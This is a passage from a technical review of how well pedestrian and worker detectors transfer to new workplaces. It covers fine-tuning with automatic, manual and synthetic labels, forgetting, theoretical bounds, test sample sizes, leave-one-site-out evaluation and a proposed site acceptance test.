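However, a detector can do better than the labels it learns from. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four lidar detectors, originally trained on driving data, for a sensor on a bicycle. Several other detectors and a tracker labelled the 941 training frames. The four detectors' AP for pedestrians ranged from 28 to 52 before fine-tuning and from 60 to 71 afterwards, while the automatic labels scored 51.7.

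Finkbeiner and colleagues checked only the 86 test frames by hand. Those frames came from three 15-second sequences kept out of training, but the training footage shows the same part of Munich. The annotator also made the test labels by correcting automatic ones, which may have slightly favoured detectors trained on labels from the same source.

### Labelled images of people

Labelling by hand costs the most, but a small number of examples can make a large difference. Jayawickrama and colleagues used just 29 labelled frames to adapt detectors to their crane's lidar. The frames showed three people moving around under the crane. The test used 76 frames of the same workspace with ten other people, and counted a detection as correct at an IoU of only 0.1. This is the recall within five metres of the sensor:

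| Detector | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 52.2% | 84.7% |
| VoxelNeXt | 42.9% | 72.9% |
| PointPillars | 0% | 43.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 0% | 24.1% |
| Voxel R-CNN | No version for people | 7.9% |

Within one metre of the lidar, where its beams point almost straight down, SECOND's recall rose from 28.6% to 82.8%. Driving data contains hardly any such views, so a few examples may have been especially useful there.

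The test measures how well the detectors find new people in a room they were trained on. That is the right test for one crane, but it doesn't show how well they would work if the company moved the sensor to another hall. With the same 29 frames, three of the five detectors still missed more than half the people.

The largest trial with labelled workplace images, *Towards Deep Continual Workspace Monitoring* (Çelik, Urhan and colleagues, 2024), used ordinary cameras. It had 900 training and 100 test images of people and forklifts from each of 20 warehouses, factories and other sites. The researchers used a small SSD detector pre-trained on COCO and scored it at an IoU of 0.75, which is stricter than usual.

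The detector had a mean AP of 81.7 when trained on all 20 sites together, but only 48.7 when trained on 15 sites and tested on the other five. So even 13,500 images from other workplaces didn't make up for having none from the test sites.

Part of that 33-point gap may have other causes. The two averages cover different sets of sites, and the five new ones could be harder. Each site's training and test images also come from the same fixed cameras, so some test images may be nearly identical to training images.

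### How many labelled images are enough?

No published curve seems to show how recall for workers rises with the number of labelled site images. The trials range from 29 lidar frames to 900 camera images per site and use different detectors and scoring, so their results can't be combined into one curve.

Pre-training probably explains why such a small number of frames helped at the crane. *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation Using Target-Oriented Domain Augmentation for 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that training failed when the only data was 28 or 56 labelled frames of driving lidar.

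Two recent studies of objects other than pedestrians suggest that detectors trained on a small labelled set perform better when automatic labels supplement it. In *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a detector trained on 50 hand-labelled images found schools in aerial photographs with an AP of 30.2. Pre-training the detector on automatically labelled images before fine-tuning it on the 50 raised the AP to 70.5.

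In *Adapt, Label, Distill*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SAM 3 on labels for about 5% of the training images in each of six datasets, used it to label the rest, and trained a small detector on all the images. The detector's mean AP was 51.6, compared with 45.7 when trained on only the initial 5% and 57.3 when trained with human labels for every image.

Results varied widely between datasets. AP rose from 30.8 to 51.6 on a waste-sorting dataset, close to the 54.1 reached with full labels, but fell from 73.0 to 69.8 on X-ray images. The initial fine-tuning was also essential, as SAM 3 averaged only 14.9 on the six datasets before it and 53.2 afterwards. A company that relies on a large general model to label its footage should check a sample of the boxes first.

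### Synthetic people

Synthetic images come with labels because the simulator sets each person's position. *Visual Compiler* (2016) describes a method for making such images for a particular camera. The method needs one picture of the scene, the camera's parameters and a rough 3D layout. It uses these to render people at realistic sizes in different parts of the view, and trains a detector without any real images of people.

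*MixedPeds* (2017) combines rendered people with unlabelled footage from the camera the detector will use. On driving video, the resulting detectors outperformed general-purpose ones by 5% to 13%. The comparison predates current detectors, which may leave less room for improvement.

In *GDPR-Compliant Person Recognition in Industrial Environments Using MEMS-LiDAR and Hybrid Data* (2026), Basile, Sprute and colleagues recorded and labelled real lidar scans outdoors at their institute and generated others in simulated street scenes with pedestrian crossings and a footpath. They trained the detector SECOND on sets of 2,100 scans and tested it on about 230 scans from the entrance area of a factory, which appeared in neither the real nor the simulated training data.

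| Real scans | Synthetic scans | AP in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 2,100 | 27 |
| 1,050 | 1,050 | 54 |
| 630 | 1,470 | 45 |

Replacing half the real lidar scans with synthetic ones raised AP by 44 points, whereas replacing half of KITTI's images with synthetic pedestrians raised it by only 7 points on another dataset. The real lidar scans had unusually little variety, with a single viewpoint and few crowded scenes, so the synthetic scans could add more.

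Basile and colleagues consider a result of 54 insufficient for the intended use. They left out factory data to isolate the effect of the simulation, and they expect that adding it would improve the result considerably. Unlike the crane study, theirs is a real test at a new site, which is one reason the results look so different.

### Forgetting earlier training

Fine-tuning can erase some of what a detector learned before, because it changes the same network that stores that learning. Çelik and colleagues measured this loss by training their detector on the 20 sites one after another, then testing it on all of them.

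| Training | Mean AP over the 20 sites |
|---|---|
| One site after another | 37.1 |
| The same, limiting changes to the most important parts of the network | 40.9 |
| The same, mixing in stored images from earlier sites | 71.2 |
| All sites together | 81.7 |

The stored images recovered most of the loss, although there were only 200 in total, or ten per site by the end. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto, 2025) also found that combining stored images with training the new version to imitate the old one reduced forgetting in YOLO detectors.

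Fine-tuning doesn't always cause forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) reports no measurable loss on COCO after fine-tuning YOLOv8 to recognize fruit, with a separate set of output layers for the original objects. Çelik and colleagues tried separate output layers for each site, but these alone gave only 36.6. The results may differ simply because one round of fine-tuning causes less forgetting than 20.

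A supplier could keep a separate copy of the detector for each site, so that retraining for one doesn't worsen results at another. But even a company with a single site has reason to keep the original data in the training set. In the farm trial, mixing in COCO images raised recall on the farm's own images from 63.3 to 70.1. Ordinary warehouse footage also may not show anyone lying on the floor or any visitors without vests. A detector trained only on that footage could get better at finding typical workers but worse at finding these people.

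### Updates while the detector is in use

Some systems keep training as new data arrives. Jia and colleagues simulated this with DROW3, using batches of eight laser scans. When each batch mixed scans from all the training recordings, AP rose from 70.8 to more than 74 in fewer than 100 updates. When the detector trained on one recording at a time, as it would on a robot entering a new building, its accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell sharply.

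The same thing happened with human labels, so label errors weren't the cause. The batches were too similar to one another. A site could reduce the problem by collecting images over several shifts before training, instead of updating the detector on images from the last few minutes.

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes how an image classifier that learns from its own labels can accumulate errors, gradually or quickly, until it assigns nearly everything to a few classes. A common safeguard is to have a second, slowly changing copy of the model supply the labels. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that this only delays the collapse on long streams of images, while using a copy that never changes prevents it.

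Some tests end in collapse, but *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no lasting decline for three methods over 256 batches of artificially degraded images. That is a short run compared with months of camera use.

After any update, the company needs to test the detector again on labelled site images kept out of training. It also needs to recheck the confidence threshold, since retraining can change the scores. Bosch's warehouse-trained lidar detector, for example, had a higher AP than the original but no better peak F1. The test images should include crouching, partly hidden and unusually dressed people, even if they are rare at the site. The company should keep the previous version in case the new one detects fewer of these people.

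## What tests elsewhere can tell about an untested site

A company has only results from other places until it installs a camera or labels images at its own site. Learning theory describes what would have to be true for those results to hold there, and statistical methods can estimate how much testing at the site it would take to find out whether they do.

### A bound on the error in a new place

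Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known theoretical result. It applies to classifiers that answer yes or no, for example to whether a small crop of an image shows a person. Call the place that supplied the labelled data the source, S, and the new place the target, T. For every classifier in a chosen set,

*e*(T) ≤ *e*(S) + ½*d* + λ

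- *e*(S) and *e*(T) are the shares of crops that the classifier gets wrong in each place. An ordinary same-dataset test estimates *e*(S).
- *d* measures how different the images are. Any two classifiers in the set disagree on some share of the crops from S and some share of those from T. The largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of classifiers, is half of *d*.
- λ is the joint error. It is the smallest total that any single classifier in the set can reach when its errors in S and T are added together.

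To prove the bound, let *b* be the classifier with the smallest joint error. Another classifier's error in T is at most *b*'s error there plus the share of crops on which the two disagree. That share is at most ½*d* larger than the share on which they disagree in S. In S, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that share is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these up gives the bound.

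Estimating *d* doesn't require labelling people. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell which place each crop came from. Strictly, it has to be the best classifier from a set built out of those disagreements. If it is wrong on 45% of the crops from each place, *d* is 2 × (1 − 0.45 − 0.45) = 0.2. A person classifier with a source error of 5% would then have a target error of at most 15% plus λ.

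If the places are easy to tell apart and only 5% of the guesses are wrong, *d* is 1.8 and the limit rises to 95% plus λ. This second case is more realistic because streets and warehouses look so different, but its limit is too high to be useful.

Estimating *d* from a limited number of images adds a further correction, which grows with the flexibility of the classifiers. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set of classifiers can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million images from each place, the correction at 95% confidence is 0.68. It would be larger for modern neural networks, which are far more flexible.

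A detector may still work at a new site when the bound guarantees nothing useful, because the bound covers the worst case. For example, Cascade R-CNN performed no worse on CityPersons when it was trained on EuroCity Persons than when it was trained on CityPersons itself, although a network could probably learn to tell the two datasets apart.

### The term that needs labels from the site

Computing the joint error λ requires labelled images from the new site, because λ includes the error there. Unlabelled images can't replace them. Suppose the images from two sites look identical and forklift drivers appear in 20% of the crops, but drivers are labelled as people to detect at only one site. Then *d* is zero, yet any single classifier's errors at the two sites must add up to at least 20%.

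Ben-David and colleagues expect such differences in labelling to be small in practice. This assumption about the new site is often reasonable, but a company that labelled enough images there to check it could measure the detector's error on them directly and wouldn't need the bound.

Later theory hasn't removed this difficulty. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks most of the bounds it reviews as containing a term that can't be estimated. It also lists several impossibility results for learners that have only unlabelled data from the new site.

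For detectors there is a further problem. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* gives four reasons why the bound doesn't carry over from classification:

- A detector outputs a set of boxes with scores, which the scorer has to match to people, whereas a classifier gives one answer per example.
- AP depends on how all the detections rank against one another, so it isn't an average of separate errors.
- The bound assumes fixed inputs, but a detector's later stages work on regions that its own first stage proposed.
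- The error of those later stages also depends on how many people the first stage proposed at all.

A company could avoid most of these problems by asking a simpler question, such as whether anyone is in a marked danger zone. The whole system is then a yes-or-no classifier, so the bound applies again. But *d* would still be large and λ still unknown, so the company would learn very little from the bound.

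### How many encounters to test

Testing at the site avoids these assumptions. The natural unit to count is an encounter, which begins when someone enters an area where the system should react and ends when an alarm would come too late. A miss is an encounter in which the system gives no alarm in time.

If the true miss rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 encounters. So 299 encounters without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. A test with a few misses can show the same thing if it is longer:

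| Misses in the test | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

If staging an encounter takes two minutes, 299 encounters take about ten hours and 2,995 take about 100 hours. Most sites can manage ten hours, but 100 is expensive. Yet a miss rate of 1% may not be good enough, because at a site with 200 encounters a day it means two misses a day.

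A good detector can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. With a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A company that expects a few misses should plan a longer test from the start, because extending a failed test until it passes would make the 95% confidence meaningless.

### Thousands of frames from a hundred encounters

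Video frames from the same encounter show the same person in the same clothes against the same background, so a detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Because a camera records thousands of frames in minutes, counting frames instead of encounters would overstate the amount of independent evidence.

The usual correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of frames per encounter and *r* is the correlation between results in the same encounter. With 30 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is 27.1, so 3,000 frames are worth about 111 independent ones. That is only slightly more than the 100 encounters they came from. Doubling the frame rate would give 6,000 frames, but they would still be worth about 111 independent ones.

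If a detector had no misses, its miss rate would be put below 0.1% by 3,000 independent frames, but only below about 2.7% by 111. The 0.9 is assumed, and a site would have to estimate its own value from recordings.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show that software can become too doubtful that an object exists if it treats missed detections in successive frames as independent. In an example from KITTI, a lidar detector misses a car for three time steps and then detects it again, probably because the car was distant and had black surfaces that absorbed the laser. If each miss were independent and had a 5% chance, three in a row would happen once in 8,000 tries, and the calculated probability that the car exists would drop from 99.9% to 11%. When Motro and Ghosh allow for failures that persist, it drops only to 87.5%.

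The same assumption can make a detector look much safer than it is. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) treats frames as independent when calculating how many a detector needs to find someone. If frames were independent, a detector with 90% recall per frame would miss a person in five successive frames only once in 100,000 encounters. If the missed 10% of frames all belong to the same people, such as those in dark clothing, the detector misses one person in ten however long they stay in view. Recall per frame is the same in both cases, so a benchmark of per-frame recall can't distinguish them.

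### What success at other sites shows

A supplier may have tested its product at other workplaces. To predict whether it will work at a new one, the unit is the site, and the number of encounters at each site matters much less. The same formula then gives the largest share of sites that could still fail:

| Sites tested, all passed | Share of sites that could still fail (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
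| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

A detector that passes at all ten test sites could still fail at one site in four. Even that figure assumes the ten were a random sample of the sites where the detector might be used. Suppliers are more likely to test where a customer is willing and the camera fits easily, and to publish the tests that went well.

A test set can contain many images but cover only a few sites. *Rohbau3D-Semantics* (2026) is a dataset of 3D scans from 14 building sites, but its 96 test scans come from only two of them. The paper therefore treats the results as a reference for two unseen projects and warns against taking them as evidence about building sites in general.

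### Leave-one-site-out tests

Developers with data from several sites can use leave-one-site-out testing to estimate how well a detector will work at a new site. They train the detector on all the sites but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every site has had its turn. Medical statisticians call this leave-one-cluster-out or internal-external cross-validation. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) explains that leaving out single observations instead gives overly optimistic results, because the model has already trained on others from the same cluster.

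Few pedestrian detection studies rotate which sites they hold out for testing. The workplace trial by Çelik and colleagues held out one fixed group of five sites. The closest match for detection comes from medicine. In *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection*, Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to find dividing cells in microscope images of seven tumour types from people and dogs. The laboratory and scanner also vary between tumour types, much as workplaces differ in several ways at once.

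| Tumour type tested | F1, trained on all seven | F1, trained on the other six | AP, trained on all seven | AP, trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast (human) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Lung (dog) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lymphosarcoma (dog) | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Mast cell (dog) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Neuroendocrine (human) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
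| Soft tissue (dog) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Melanoma (human) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

F1 falls by about five points on average, but six of the tumour types lose between zero and five points and lymphosarcoma loses 16. Using the average to predict the result for a new tumour type would have greatly underestimated the loss for lymphosarcoma. The spread between sites is therefore at least as useful to a buyer as the average.

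Aubreville and colleagues attribute the lymphosarcoma result to a large difference in appearance, including smaller cells. The AP columns suggest, more specifically, that the threshold chosen on the other six tumour types doesn't suit this one. AP doesn't depend on a threshold, and for lymphosarcoma it is no lower when the detector has never trained on that tumour type, so the detector apparently still ranks dividing cells above other things. In *Metric discordance under MIDOG++ domain shift*, de Souza (2026) trained new detectors on the same data and used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Those detectors also found too few dividing cells in lymphosarcoma.

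*Out the Window* (2019) tested a program that recognizes activities in surveillance video of five scenes. Normally, the training and test clips in that data come from the same cameras. When each scene in turn was left out of training and used for testing, scores for recognizing turning vehicles fell by more than 30 points on average. People pulling things also became harder to recognize, because one scene had only a red cart and another only a hand truck. A detector trained at one warehouse could similarly depend on that warehouse's trolleys.

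A left-out site may be harder than the others, as CityPersons is harder than Caltech. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) describes a control for this, using farm images from three areas. The control compares two models on the same frames from one area, and only one of the models has trained on other frames from that area.

Even a complete set of these tests is weak evidence about sites outside it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that leaving out each of three medical centres in turn doesn't prove how a model will perform at a fourth. De Souza also declines to treat the spread across seven tumour types as a margin of error for future types.

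### Thresholds and copies in a search for missing people

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured how well a person detector's threshold transfers between locations. They trained YOLO11n, a small one-stage detector, on drone photographs from mountain search exercises, and set its threshold at one location to give a chosen number of false alarms per image. They then used the same threshold at 15 locations that the detector hadn't been trained on.

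The detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. In the worst case, a threshold meant to give one false alarm per image gave 3.08. The log-average miss rate can't reveal this problem because its thresholds are chosen on the test images.

Venkat and Anjali also checked whether the published test images were really new. In the version of the mountain dataset they used, 66 of 103 test images were exact copies of training images. In a second dataset, of thermal images, frames from every recording block appeared in both the training and test sets. Their own small detector found 32.7% of people in the published test, but only 12.3% when they held out whole blocks from training. They call this comparison exploratory because they chose some of the detector's settings using images from the held-out blocks, which would, if anything, have made the 12.3% too high.

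A buyer who reads that a product did well on "unseen images" should therefore ask whether the sites were unseen too.

### Benchmark scores and alarms at work

The strictest setting used in the log-average miss rate allows 0.01 false positives per image, which is 360 false detections an hour at ten images a second. If every false detection set off an alarm, a limit of one alarm per eight-hour shift would be about 3,000 times stricter, at one false detection in 288,000 images. A detector's miss rate at that limit could be much higher than its published score.

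The best version of the drone system that Venkat and Anjali tested gives about 77 false detections a minute. A product that combines repeated detections of the same object would raise fewer alarms than that, so they want future tests to count distinct false alerts instead.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows how requirements for a safety system can differ from a benchmark. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out the safety argument for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, tested only in simulation. The requirements apply when radar has found an object less than four seconds from a collision:

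- The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It may give at most 0.001 false positives per image within 80 metres, a tenth of the strictest benchmark setting.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it may not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The third requirement limits consecutive misses, which an average over separate frames can't do. The radar condition also keeps false positives manageable, because the camera's output matters only when something is already in the way.

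Benchmarks also don't measure how much time a detection leaves to stop. Suppose a forklift moves at 3 metres a second, needs 4 metres to stop after an alarm, and approaches someone from 9 metres away. At ten images a second, the camera takes 30 images before the forklift reaches the person. Detector A detects the person in every third image, starting at 8.4 metres. Detector B misses the person in the first 18 images and detects them in the other 12, starting at 3.6 metres. B has the higher recall, 40% against 33%, but its alarm comes too late. A's alarm comes in time unless the product filters out brief detections.

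Researchers have proposed scores that account for how dangerous a missed object is. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each object by its distance and by whether it is on a collision course, so a missed car right beside the vehicle gets nearly the maximum weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a stricter score. In one KITTI scene, a detector finds five of nine objects with no false positives, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%, but its safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the vehicle could hit.

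A single workplace probably doesn't need a weighted score. The company knows its machines' speeds and stopping distances, so it can count how many alarms came in time.

### A site acceptance test

Article 5 of the European Union's Directive 2009/104/EC requires employers to have competent people inspect work equipment whose safety depends on how it is installed. They must do this after installation and before first use, and again after assembly at a new site. For equipment that can deteriorate dangerously, the article also requires special inspections after events such as modifications or accidents. A camera that depends on its height and angle seems to fit the first description, but the article doesn't specify a detection rate or a number of trials.

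A company could fill that gap with a test along these lines:

1. **Define a timely alarm.** Use the machine's top speed and stopping distance to work out how far away the person must be when the alarm sounds.
2. **List the people and conditions to cover.** Include crouching, kneeling and lying down, people partly behind loads, visitors without vests, and the darkest and brightest parts of the day.
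3. **Install the camera in its final position and set the threshold there.** Use footage from the site that won't be part of the test. Then leave the threshold, the software and any alarm filters unchanged.
4. **Decide how many encounters to run and how many misses to allow.** Write both numbers down before starting.
5. **Stage the encounters.** Use many different people over several days and shifts, because 299 walks by the same three colleagues aren't independent. Keep the machine stationary, or use a dummy when it has to move.
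6. **Run the system during normal work and count false alarms per hour.** If false alarms are independent, about 24 hours without one show with 95% confidence that they come less than once per eight-hour shift.
7. **After a failure, fix the cause and test again with new encounters.** A detector adjusted to pass the old ones may have improved only on those.

A good overall result can hide a high miss rate for one group of pedestrians. If 29 of the 299 encounters involve someone crouching and the detector misses none of them, the test shows only that the miss rate for crouching people is below about 10%. To show that it is below 1%, the company would need 299 encounters with crouching people, with no misses. Most sites will have to choose one or two groups to test this way, based on which accidents are most likely there.

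A pass is also valid only for a limited time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that testing a medical model in one place, at one time, gives only a snapshot of its performance. At a workplace, the company should repeat the test when someone moves the camera or changes its lens, when the site gets new lighting, workwear or shelving, and after any retraining or software update. It should also repeat the test after an accident or near miss that the system failed to detect.

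Running all 299 encounters after every small change may be impractical. If the miss rate has risen to 10%, a check with 29 encounters has a 95% chance of including at least one miss, so it can catch serious failures in about an hour. It can't confirm that the rate is still below 1%. Some changes, such as low winter sun through a loading door, happen without anyone altering the system, so the company should also schedule these checks on fixed dates through the year.
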